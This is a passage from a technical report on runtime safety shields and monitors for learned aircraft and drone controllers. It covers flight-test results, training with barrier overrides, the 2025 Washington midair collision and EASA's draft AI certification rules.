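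They also say that bounded control can leave their optimisation with no solution near the boundary, and that they have not worked out when this happens. An accurate network would not fix that, because the exact barrier has the same problem. In long simulations, their method made up to twice as much progress towards its waypoints as a distance-based barrier, with half the collision rate. This is an improvement, but some aircraft still collided, so it is not evidence of a working safety guarantee.

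Engineers can still use such a network without trusting it. It could make gentle corrections early, while a backup-set monitor with a checked model makes the final decision on every command. Errors in the network would then reduce efficiency without weakening the proof.

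## Shields in simulation and flight tests

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which keeps fighter pilots from flying into the ground, has the longest service record of any shield. It works like the switching shields described above but supervises a human rather than a neural network. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a controllable aircraft into terrain accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

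### Auto GCAS and its order of priorities

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes the sequence. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a 5 g climb and then hands back control.

The height this takes depends mainly on how steep the dive is. In the wings-level model used earlier, an aircraft flying at constant speed V in a dive of angle γ, pulling n g, loses

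(V²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

At 800 ft/s (474 kn) and 5 g, an aircraft loses about 2,340 ft pulling out of a 60° dive but only 19 ft pulling out of a 5° dive. It loses another 690 ft in the steep dive, or 70 ft in the shallow one, for each second it spends rolling upright first. No fixed trigger height would work for both, because one high enough for the steep dive would rule out low flying.

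The system can take over thousands of feet above the ground. Popular Science reports two incidents over a Nevada range in which the pilot lost consciousness under high g. The system took over at about 2,600 ft above the ground in one case and 4,000 ft in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete the recovery.

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in strict order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which includes staying within the limits of the aircraft and pilot. Second, it must not impede the pilot, who has to be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above the recovery.

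This order makes sense because needless interventions can easily outnumber useful ones. If a pilot needed rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours and the system wrongly pulled up once in 1,000, there would be 100 needless pull-ups for every rescue. Any of them could cause a collision in close formation, and pilots would have good reason to switch the system off. Test pilots therefore look for false alarms as well as missed ones. In 2019, one flew an F-35C at low level through West Virginia to confirm that the software did not intervene needlessly, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

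Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and recorded no failures. If those tests resembled real emergencies, we can be 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 560 real ones. The F-16 fleet began receiving it in September 2014. Air Force Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, the first during a steep strafing attack.

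*Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The 13 pilots already exceed the 10 lives that the Air Force once expected the system to save over the rest of the F-16 fleet's service. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* also claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 ground-collision deaths. Counts of saves can't confirm that percentage because they leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent, and they don't measure needless interventions.

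The Auto GCAS saves are still the best evidence that a shield can work in service. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting the system to two more aircraft types. Developers have also built a companion system to prevent collisions between aircraft, and Weber describes a version that combines the two.

### Guardrails on the X-62A

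Auto GCAS takes full control for a few seconds. Guardrails, a blending shield from Singletary and colleagues, instead shares control with the pilot, and can do so for minutes at a time. They tested it in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and published the results in March 2026. The tests covered 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot flew every one, with instructions to try to break the limits. The researchers left avoiding other aircraft to future work.

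| Limits in force | What the pilot tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, requesting far more than 4 g | The command stayed within limits, but the measured load factor overshot slightly |
| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Climbed at the ceiling, then dived at the floor | The aircraft stayed inside, bouncing gently near the floor |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew alongside the fence |
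| Geofence and floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about 5° down | The shield banked the aircraft to about 60° and raised the nose |
| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | The aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor, with small load-factor overshoots |

The overshoots happened because the aircraft's response was more complex than the model's. Guardrails enforces the load-factor limit by clamping the command u. In its model, the actual load factor N follows the command according to

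Ṅ = (u − N)/τ

where τ sets how quickly it responds. N can approach u under this equation but never pass it, so a clamp at 4 g appears to be enough. Many real control systems do overshoot. For example, a lightly oscillating system with a damping ratio of 0.7 goes about 4.6% beyond a sudden change in command. If the pilot pulled from 1 g to 4 g, it would peak at about 4.14 g. Clamping the command at 3.87 g would keep the peak at 4 g.

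Singletary and colleagues suggest either a margin of this sort or a fuller model of the response. The overshoots did no harm because they were fractions of a g on an aircraft type that can turn at more than 8 g. But they contradict the claim that Guardrails kept every prescribed limit in every test. It kept the altitude and geofence limits, but it kept only the commanded load factor within bounds, not the actual load factor.

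The altitude test showed a conflict between protecting the aircraft and leaving the pilot in control. The shield never took full control and quickly gave control back when the pilot turned away from a limit. But it began to act relatively far above the floor, and while the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bounced for part of the next 50 seconds or so.

The blending parameter β affects how early and how abruptly the shield acts. The table shows this for an aircraft descending at a steady 100 ft/s, with illustrative values of β.

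| β (per foot) | Shield has a 10% share of control | Shield has a 50% share | Time from 10% to full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 460 ft inside the boundary | 139 ft | 4.6 s |
| 0.02 | 115 ft inside the boundary | 35 ft | 1.2 s |

The larger value lets the pilot fly longer without intervention but gives the shield less time to take over smoothly. A stronger backup manoeuvre could also reduce the bouncing, but it would oppose the pilot more forcefully.

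Enforcing several limits at once uses up the aircraft's control reserve. In one test, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75° to keep it inside the fence. At that bank, the 4 g limit leaves so little spare lift that stopping a 50 ft/s descent would take about 44 seconds and 1,100 ft. To recover sooner, the aircraft would have to reduce its bank, which would widen its turn towards the fence. To handle this conflict, the shield must predict the whole manoeuvre and start it early enough to meet both limits.

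That prediction leaves out changes in airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly during some of the tests. The researchers propose limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

Fourteen successes are a small sample. Even if the test situations had been chosen at random, the results would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. The tests are more valuable for showing that the method runs on a real aircraft and still works when a pilot acts against it. They do not show how well it would work with a neural network, which could change its commands faster than a pilot or push against a limit in ways a pilot would not.

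### Learned pilots on the same aircraft

Learned agents have also flown the X-62A, under a different safety arrangement. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes Have Remy, a project by the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin. Engineers trained agents in randomised simulations and chose the best performers for flight. Human pilots took off, used a tablet to hand control to the agent, and stood by while it evaded simulated missiles over Edwards.

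An automatic monitor backs up the pilots on this aircraft. Kerianne Hobbs, who leads safe-autonomy research at AFRL, explains that the monitor takes the aircraft's limits, such as its maximum speed, and tightens them to create a "sandbox". If the learned controller leaves the sandbox, the monitor switches control to a human, who recovers the aircraft. A Learjet used for similar research has the same kind of setup.

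The monitor is simple because the pilot performs the backup manoeuvre. It does not require calculating a control-invariant set, provided the sandbox is small enough for a person to recover from any point on its edge. The sandbox must therefore leave room for the pilot's reaction time. If the pilot takes two seconds to regain control, an aircraft descending at 100 ft/s needs 200 ft more altitude than it would with an instant automatic recovery.

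These flights are good evidence that engineers can test a learned agent safely, but much weaker evidence of how safe the agent would be alone. To judge that, engineers would need to know how often the monitor tripped or the pilot took over, and what would have happened otherwise. An uncrewed aircraft would also need an automatic recovery, because it has no pilot on board to take over.

### A shield that stays on during training

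Without a shield, a controller breaks limits many times during reinforcement learning. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, kept a shield active throughout training. Their simulated 7 kg drone had to stay between 15 and 20 m/s, within set pitch limits and above 400 m. The controller chose thrust, load factor (up to 2.5 g) and bank angle (up to 30°) ten times a second, and earned rewards for approaching a series of five waypoints and passing close to each.

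The shield's barrier was the smallest of five margins. Four covered the upper and lower limits on speed and pitch, and the fifth covered the height left after a recovery. The backup command levelled the wings, raised the nose and adjusted the thrust to hold speed. Finding the smallest safe change to the learned command was too hard to do exactly in real time, because the aircraft's motion depends on bank angle in a complicated way. The researchers therefore compared three approximations:

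- Switch straight to the backup command whenever the learned command is unsafe.
- Search along the line between the learned command and the backup for the nearest safe command.
- Train a second network to suggest a closer safe command, check it, and fall back on the line search if necessary.

The researchers compared the third version with five standard learning methods that had no barrier. They trained each method for five million steps and repeated every experiment five times.

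| Method | Treatment of safety | Result for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Ignores it | Highest reward and highest safety cost |
| LAG | Adds an adjustable penalty for violations | Few violations by the end, but did not learn the task |
| CPO | Limits the expected cost of violations | Few violations by the end, but did not learn the task |
| FAC | Adds a penalty that varies with the situation | Fewer violations, with much lower reward than TRPO |
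| USL | Corrects commands using a learned estimate of cost | No safer once corrections began, and reward fell |
| Barrier override | Replaces every unsafe command | No violations, with reward close to TRPO's |

Every method without a barrier had at least 10,000 unsafe training episodes, while the override had none. Part of TRPO's higher reward came from flight that the override would have blocked. Each waypoint could be up to 25 m above or below the previous one, but the pitch limit allowed a height change of only about 17 m over the 100 m between them. Considered separately, about 30% of the legs were too steep to fly within that limit.

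The three overrides earned nearly the same reward on the drone, although switching changed the learned commands much more than the other two did. Switching also intervened least often. Squires and colleagues think the controller learned to avoid triggering an override because it would be disruptive. Smooth corrections help a pilot, but a controller that learns from the shield's interventions may benefit more from abrupt ones that make the limit obvious. Each round of training took 19.9 seconds with switching and 34.5 seconds with the override that uses a second network, though the latter earned more reward in a separate driving task.

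The absence of violations depends on an idealised aircraft whose bank and load factor change as soon as the controller commands them. In a 10° dive at 20 m/s, the barrier leaves only about 1.2 m of height for the recovery. If a real drone took half a second to respond, it would sink another 1.7 m before starting to recover. The result supports the theorem and the training method, but a real drone would need a barrier that accounts for its response delays.

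### A shield added after training

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) adds a shield only after the controller has finished learning. A quadrotor with a single forward-facing camera flies through simulated forests to a series of waypoints. A network with 18 million parameters turns colour and depth images into commands for speed and rate of turn.

The first version of the network learned by imitating an expert planner that had a complete map. It would have looked excellent in an open-loop comparison with the expert, since the median error in its first speed command on recorded expert flights was only 0.02 m/s, but it failed all 60 missions. It had learned to repeat its previous command, which is almost always close to correct when an expert is flying. Lee found that replacing the previous command with one from another moment changed the output by 0.85 m/s, while replacing the image or the destination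 changed it by 0.01 m/s.

Lee then let the network fly in simulation while the expert labelled each situation the network reached with the right command. The expert also took over when the drone came too close to an obstacle or strayed from its path. This raised the success rate to only 11.1% to 21.1% across six versions of the controller.

The original design already had a learned safety layer. Five prediction networks forecast the encoded camera view a tenth of a second ahead, and when their forecasts disagreed, the drone slowed down or stopped. A separate rule limited its speed so that it could stop within the free space visible in the current image. This was not enough, for two main reasons:

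- The camera covered only 73° horizontally. In 26% to 36% of decisions, the controller commanded a direction that the camera could not see or had no valid depth for.
- The stopping rule allowed at most 0.53 seconds before braking took effect. The simulated drone took 0.24 seconds to respond at all, and its speed then changed gradually, with a time constant of 0.5 seconds.

Lee added a deterministic shield with no learned parameters and no map. It stores obstacles for 15 seconds after the camera last detected them. It predicts the drone's position 0.4 seconds ahead and limits how fast the drone may approach each nearby point. The limit is 1.5 m/s at one metre outside the 0.55 m safety radius, for example. The shield also limits horizontal speed to 0.7 m/s in directions outside the camera's view, unless the drone is retracing its path. If the drone gets within 0.45 m of a stored point, the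 shield backs it up along the route it has just flown and then nudges it towards the waypoint.

The best controller flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield:

| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the mission | 38 (21.1%) | 94 (52.2%) |
| Crashed | 130 (72.2%) | 40 (22.2%) |
| Ran out of time | 5 (2.8%) | 42 (23.3%) |
| Other | 7 (3.9%) | 4 (2.2%) |

All six versions of the controller improved by at least 30 percentage points. The best controller still completed 52.1% of the 144 missions that Lee had never used to revise it, so tuning the shield to the test does not fully explain the gain.

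The shield prevented 90 crashes overall, but completed missions rose by only 56, mostly because more missions timed out. Unlike a quadrotor, an aeroplane cannot hover until time runs out. The drone was also slow, averaging 1.16 to 1.36 m/s with the shield on, and flew only among stationary obstacles.

Lee had to remove a safety feature that limited speed whenever the prediction networks disagreed, because it intervened too much. It held the drone at 1 m/s for an average of 18 seconds per mission. The shield could also cause crashes. In a trial of its first version, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone, mostly into obstacles beside or behind the camera. "Do no harm" is the first priority of Auto GCAS, to guard against this kind of failure.

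Lee claims no formal guarantee for the shield. A theorem shows that the speed limit works for one stationary obstacle if the drone follows commands exactly. The real design has to handle delays and several obstacles at once, and correcting for one obstacle may break the limit for another. The shield also cannot avoid an obstacle that the camera has never seen or that is no longer in the shield's memory.

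### Shielding during training or only in use

These two studies differ in too many ways to show that shielding during training eliminates violations while shielding only in use leaves a 22% crash rate. Squires and colleagues gave their shield an exact model and limits that it could check directly from the aircraft's state. Lee's shield had to detect trees with a narrow camera and allow for a slow response. The vehicles, tasks and learning methods also differed.

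A learned controller can adapt to a shield that is on from the start of training. In the drone experiments, even the crude switching override reduced performance only slightly, because the controller came to trigger it less often. Lee's controller had no chance to adapt. It tended to copy its last command, so it could have stayed at rest indefinitely after a stop, and the shield had to include a special nudge to get it moving again.

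Engineers can use a shield added after training with a controller they did not train, and they can revise the shield without retraining the controller. Lee changed the shield after studying its crashes and used the same design with six controllers. Squires and colleagues tested an approach in which the controller learns with the shield in place, so engineers who change the shield might have to retrain the controller.

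A controller trained with a shield could also come to depend on it. If interventions reduce the reward only slightly, training does little to keep the controller away from the limits, and it may fly badly if the shield fails. The switching results suggest that a more disruptive override can reduce this dependence, but the researchers did not test the trained controllers with the override turned off.

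Neither study ran the comparison needed to measure the effect of timing. Researchers would need to train the same controller with and without a shield, then fly each version with the shield on and off. They would also have to count interventions and completed missions along with violations, because a shield could prevent every violation by never letting the aircraft approach its destination.

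## Flying outside the assumed limits

When a condition behind a safety proof fails, such as a maximum speed or a prompt pilot response, the guarantee no longer applies, but the aircraft is not necessarily in danger. For example, the load-factor overshoots on the X-62A broke a modelling assumption but did no harm. Safety then depends on how much spare distance is left and whether anything detects the failure while a safe response is still possible.

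A 10% speed error shows how quickly a margin can disappear. An aircraft flying at 200 ft/s with 30° of bank has to start turning about 1,550 ft from the centre of a fixed zone with a 500 ft radius. If it is actually flying at 220 ft/s, its turn radius R grows with the square of the speed:

(220/200)² = 1.21, so R rises from about 2,150 ft to 2,610 ft

The formula for the latest turning point, √(2Rr + r²), now gives about 1,690 ft. If the shield still waits until 1,550 ft, the aircraft will pass

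√(1,550² + 2,610²) − 2,610 ≈ 425 ft

from the centre, which is 75 ft inside the zone. A three-second roll and a five-second pilot delay make the error larger, because the faster aircraft covers an extra 160 ft in those eight seconds. The start distance then rises from 3,150 ft to 3,450 ft.

A shield can avoid this error by using the measured speed in its calculation, or by always assuming 220 ft/s, which makes it turn earlier. Neither fix helps a network that engineers trained and checked at only one speed.

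### How each failure shows

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Possible check | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder is no faster than the limit | The range shrinks faster than the assumed speeds allow | Measure the closing speed | A fast intruder crossing from the side may close slowly |
| The intruder flies nearly straight | It leaves its predicted track | Compare predicted and measured positions | The difference appears only after the turn begins |
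| There is little wind | The aircraft drifts sideways or covers the ground too fast or too slowly | Compare GPS velocity with airspeed and heading | A gust can arrive after the check |
| The aircraft has its full turning power | It banks or turns less than the model predicts | Compare its response with the command | The loss may stay hidden until the aircraft manoeuvres |
| Sensor data are accurate and recent | Values jump, freeze or disagree | Check time stamps and compare sources | Two sources can share an error |
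| The pilot responds on time | The flight path does not change after an advisory | Start a timer with each advisory | The lost time cannot be recovered |
| There is only one intruder | A second aircraft comes into range | Count the tracks | The sensors may miss an aircraft without a transponder |

An ordinary turn by the intruder soon makes a straight-line prediction unreliable. At 200 ft/s and 3° per second, the intruder is about 130 ft off its predicted track after five seconds and 510 ft off after ten, which is more than the horizontal NMAC distance. At 1° per second, the most the HCAS table allows for, it would be only about 175 ft off after ten seconds. The shield therefore has to allow for possible turns before it can detect them.

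Wind has less effect on an encounter between two aircraft than on an encounter with a fixed obstacle, because a steady wind carries both aircraft equally and leaves their relative motion unchanged. It does change an aircraft's motion relative to the ground or a geofence. With a tailwind of 30 kn, or about 50 ft/s, the aircraft in the first example would have to start turning about 1,890 ft from the zone. Guardrails leaves wind out of its model, so it has to tolerate this kind of error at its geofence.

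Ice on the wings raises the stall speed and reduces the maximum load factor at a given airspeed. Suppose the stall speed rises from 150 to 180 ft/s. At 200 ft/s, the maximum load factor then falls from 1.78 g to 1.23 g, and the steepest level turn from about 56° of bank to 36°. The aircraft can still make the 30° turn, but not a backup manoeuvre that needs 45°. If damage limits the aircraft to 20° of bank, it must start turning earlier, about 1,915 ft from the centre. If it waited until 1,550 ft, it would pass only 335 ft from the centre.

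A reduced ability to turn is harder to detect than excess speed, which the airspeed sensor measures continuously. An iced or damaged aircraft may fly normally in a straight line, so the problem may not show until it has to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers can reduce this risk by making icing conditions a separate limit, or by having the aircraft test its response with a small roll before it relies on a large one.

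### Widening the zone for sensor errors

If engineers can put a limit on an error, they can enlarge the protected zone to cover it. Suppose the measured relative position is wrong by at most e, the data are δ seconds old, and the aircraft approaches the zone at speed c. The true relative position is then within e + cδ of the measured one. To stay at least r from the true centre, the aircraft has to stay at least

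r′ = r + e + cδ

from the measured centre. With a 100 ft position error and data half a second old at 200 ft/s, the radius grows from 500 to 700 ft. The start distance rises from 1,550 to 1,870 ft. That is an increase of 320 ft for 200 ft of added radius, because the aircraft also has to move farther to the side.

The larger zone produces needless alerts. If traffic is spread evenly and flies straight, the number of aircraft passing through the zone is proportional to its width times its height. Increasing the radius from 500 to 700 ft produces 40% more alerts. If altitude errors also require a vertical limit of 150 ft instead of 100 ft, there are 2.1 times as many alerts as with the original zone, and more than half are for aircraft that would not have entered it. Real traffic is less even, because controllers often separate aircraft by fixed vertical distances such as 1,000 ft. A modest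 increase in the zone's height may add few alerts until it reaches one of those distances, when routine passes start to trigger them.

A reachability proof can also include bounded errors. Julian and Kochenderfer present sensor error as one of the uncertainties their method can handle. Engineers use the verifier to find every advisory the network could give in a cell or within the error distance of it. Because this enlarges the search area, the proof must cover more possible paths.

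Katz and colleagues note that bearing errors from transponder signals are correlated over time, so several successive measurements may be wrong in the same direction. Averaging them therefore does not always remove the error. At a range of 10,000 ft, a 3° error moves the intruder's apparent position by about 520 ft.

No margin can cover a completely false position report. Aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions through ADS-B, and according to Katz and colleagues, a collision avoidance system must validate these positions by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder. If the range calculated from the broadcast and the range measured by interrogation differ by more than their combined error limits, the system should reject the broadcast. TCAS also withholds an advisory when its estimate of an intruder's track is highly uncertain. This prevents a manoeuvre based on bad data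 but leaves the crew without an instruction.

### Late responses and several intruders

The five-second response assumed in TCAS II applies only to a first advisory. The crew has 2.5 seconds to respond to a strengthened or reversed advisory, according to an airline manual cited in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

Suppose an intruder at the same altitude is 20 seconds away, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min. A pilot who waits five seconds and then accelerates upwards at g/4 gains about 335 ft. Waiting ten seconds reduces the gain to 210 ft, and waiting fifteen reduces it to 86 ft, which is inside the vertical NMAC limit. A timer can detect that the pilot has not responded, but the system still needs enough time to call for a stronger climb. An automatic response removes the pilot's delay, but the aircraft still takes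 time to respond.

Several intruders cause a different problem, because the best response to one may lead towards another. A simple way to choose an advisory is to add up its scores for all the intruders. In this example, one intruder is above the ownship, another is below, and higher scores are better:

| Advisory | Score for intruder above | Score for intruder below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | −20 | 10 | −10 |
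| Descend | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Level off | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Levelling off has the best total, although it is not the best response to either aircraft alone. But each score is calculated as if the ownship will be free to respond to that one intruder later, so the total can be too optimistic. To prove the system safe, engineers would have to show that at least one advisory is safe against all intruders at once, and that such an advisory remains available as the encounter develops.

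### Monitoring the operational design domain

A monitor for the operational design domain compares current conditions with the limits assumed in the safety evidence. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) explains that engineers allocate the domain to successive layers of a design, so each layer has its own domain. For example, an aircraft might fly at up to 600 kn while its neural network works at only one speed. The aircraft may then leave the network's domain if another component covers the remaining speeds.

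A monitor that checks each quantity separately can accept unsafe combinations. Suppose an aircraft stalls at 150 ft/s in straight and level flight, and its monitor accepts any speed from 160 to 250 ft/s and any bank up to 60°. A level turn at 60° requires 2 g, which raises the stall speed to about 212 ft/s. The monitor would accept 160 ft/s and 60° together, although the aircraft cannot hold a level turn in that state.

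*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that limits on the vehicle and its environment do not always match the limits of the data that matter to a learned component. A speed may be normal for the aircraft but absent from the network's training data. The paper also notes that leaving the domain can reduce performance without causing a safety problem, so an immediate emergency manoeuvre is not always the right response.

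The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Suppose a proof covers speeds up to 220 ft/s, the airspeed sensor can be wrong by 4 ft/s, and the aircraft can accelerate at 5 ft/s². If detection and response take two seconds, the monitor must act at

220 − 4 − (5 × 2) = 206 ft/s

An aircraft cruising at 200 ft/s is only 6 ft/s below the proof's speed limit, so ordinary gusts could trigger the monitor repeatedly. Extending the proof to 240 ft/s would widen this margin but require earlier turns.

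*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) requires the monitor, the switch and the alternative controller to meet a higher level of assurance than the complex function they supervise. If the monitor relies on the network's input-processing software, that software must meet the higher level too. A failure in the network must not be able to disable the monitor. The paper adds that a monitor for out-of-domain inputs needs a complete definition of the domain. Engineers can come close to a complete definition for speed and bank, but defining everything a camera might see is much harder.

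### Choosing a response

Switching to a simpler controller is the fastest response, but that controller must be safe in the conditions that caused the switch. An iced aircraft that can bank only to 36° cannot fly a 45° backup turn. The shield may need several backups, or one that recalculates the turn from measured speed and available bank angle. If no intruder is nearby, slowing down until the aircraft is back within its limits may be enough.

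A warning is more suitable when a condition changes slowly and the crew has time to correct it. It should include the limit the aircraft is approaching and the protection the crew is about to lose. For example, "turn protection unavailable above 220 ft/s" would be more useful than "outside domain".

Handing control to a pilot takes longer. FAA guidance cited by the NTSB estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to spot an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and manoeuvre. Two aircraft closing head-on at 400 ft/s cover 5,000 ft in that time. The 30° avoidance turn needs almost another 3,000 ft, so the monitor would have to hand over control when the intruder was still about 8,000 ft away. A pilot who already knew where the intruder was might need less time, but a remote pilot would also have to cope with data-link delays. If the intruder is too close for a handover to work, the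 aircraft needs an automatic response.

A system can also stop giving instructions when it leaves its domain. TCAS II does this near the ground, where an unnecessary manoeuvre could disrupt a landing.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The airliner's TCAS II gave a traffic alert 19 seconds before the collision but no instruction to climb or descend. The system issues no manoeuvre advisories below 900 ft above the ground in a descent, or 1,100 ft in a climb. The airline trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone, and these pilots did not detect the helicopter until about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that TCAS "operated as designed" but was ineffective because of its activation criteria and altitude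 limits.

The limits exist to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers set them, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger advisories in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders can help reduce these alerts by reporting whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limits. Pilots near airports also deliberately pass close to other aircraft while keeping them in sight. Around this airport, aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically about 390 times a month.

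The airliner was outside the conditions in which TCAS II gives instructions, as airliners are on every landing, and no equipment had failed. The display shows "TA ONLY" there, meaning traffic alerts only. But when investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the limits, only one correctly gave the altitude below which advisories stop.

The NTSB modelled what other equipment could have done:

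| Equipment | Result in the modelled encounter |
|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver and traffic display on the airliner | Spoken alerts at 59 and 35 seconds before the collision |
| Traffic application on the helicopter crew's tablets | Alert at 48 seconds |
| ACAS Xa with its present altitude limits | Traffic alert 8 seconds earlier than from TCAS II; no manoeuvre advisory |
| TCAS II with advisories down to 300 ft | NMAC risk more than 65% lower |
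| ACAS Xa with advisories down to 300 ft | NMAC risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr, a version under development for rotorcraft, on the helicopter | NMAC risk more than 50% lower |

The ADS-B alerts would have come 40 and 16 seconds before the actual traffic alert. They would also have included the helicopter's direction and distance, while TCAS announced only "Traffic, traffic". The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B, so the simulation also used traffic data that ground stations broadcast from radar. The crew would still have had to find the helicopter and decide what to do. No approved ADS-B receiving system was available for this type of airliner at the time.

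An alert also has to reach the pilots. The Army crew's tablets could display traffic, but their helmets could not receive the tablets' spoken warnings. Other pilots in the unit said they did not monitor their tablets on these low-level routes because flying was too demanding.

The NTSB makes a strong case for lower altitude limits in this encounter, but an incomplete one for general use. Each test used at least 100 runs of the same encounter with different surveillance errors, and assumed that pilots followed advisories after five seconds. The results do not show how many needless advisories a 300 ft limit would cause at busy airports. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA evaluate lower limits before requiring them. It also reported in January 2026 that no operational ACAS Xa system had been deployed, which contradicts the International Federation of Airworthiness's description of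 the system as already deployed.

Better collision warnings would have addressed only part of the danger. The NTSB's probable cause includes the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach and heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The NTSB lists the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor. Even with perfect altitude control, a helicopter following the river's eastern shore at the route's 200 ft maximum would have had about 75 ft of vertical separation from an airliner on the normal approach path, less than the 100 ft NMAC limit. The collision happened at about 278 ft, and the NTSB found that the Army had not adequately informed its pilots about errors in their altimeters. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reports that the Army's investigation found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management".

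### Where the legislation stands

Congress has considered two bills since the collision. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed one of them, the ROTOR Act, which would have required aircraft in busy airspace to receive ADS-B as well as transmit it. After the Pentagon withdrew its support, the bill failed in the House by one vote, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families*. The House used a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

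The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026 (AVweb, *House Passes ALERT Act*). AVweb's *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week* describes a broader plan based on FAA rulemaking, including new rules for ACAS Xa and eventually ACAS Xr. The bill would also let some private aircraft use portable ADS-B receivers. The airline pilots' union wants equipment built into the flight deck instead. The helicopter crew did not hear their tablets, which supports the union's position.

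AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* reports that on 17 November 2026 the leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced an agreement in principle under which aircraft with ADS-B transmitters would also have to carry receivers. The receivers would give crews earlier information about traffic, but would not by themselves change the altitude below which TCAS II withholds advisories.

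In December, lawmakers had still not settled the provisions for military aircraft, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The Army had planned to resume helicopter training near the airport that month but was now aiming for January, subject to an FAA safety review.

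## Making the case to regulators

At the end of 2026, a manufacturer that wants a neural network to choose or fly an aircraft's manoeuvres has guidance and draft rules for AI to work from, but no final rules. The ordinary requirements still apply, including the failure probabilities in section 25.1309 and the software standard DO-178C. Authorities and industry have not yet agreed on how a trained network can meet them.

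### Europe's draft rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much human involvement it needs, using levels set out in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it takes decisions or actions itself under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention. By these definitions, a network that advises a pilot to climb would be at Level 1. It would be at Level 2 if the autopilot followed its advisories while the crew supervised, and at Level 3 if it flew an uncrewed aircraft that nobody was supervising.

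| Document | Date | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Non-binding guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had yet to respond in September |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
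| Second proposed amendment | Planned for 2026 | Applies the general specifications to particular areas of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |

Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gives the planned date for the second proposal, and Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) gives the September position.

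EASA warns in Issue 02 that the guidance is not definitive and that following it does not guarantee approval. The agency can still apply it to a single project through a Certification Review Item, which records how an unusual feature is to meet the rules, so an approval doesn't have to wait for the final regulations.

EASA's guidance adds steps to the usual development process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through testing. They must also manage the training data, train the model and verify it, then verify it again in the form that will run on the aircraft. The usual process is drawn as a V and the extended one as a W. Luettig and colleagues point out that EASA sets high-level objectives for this process but gives little detail on how to meet them.

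NPA 2025-07 would turn part of this guidance into regulatory specifications. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal prepares for requirements on AI-based assistance and on teams of people and AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as technology-neutral.

The proposal, NPA 2025-07, also links aviation rules to the EU AI Act, the general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act lists requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. For aircraft, these requirements take effect mainly through aviation law, which Article 108 of the Act amends for this purpose. EASA presents the proposal as its response to these requirements. A manufacturer would therefore make its case to the aviation authority during the aviation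 approval process.

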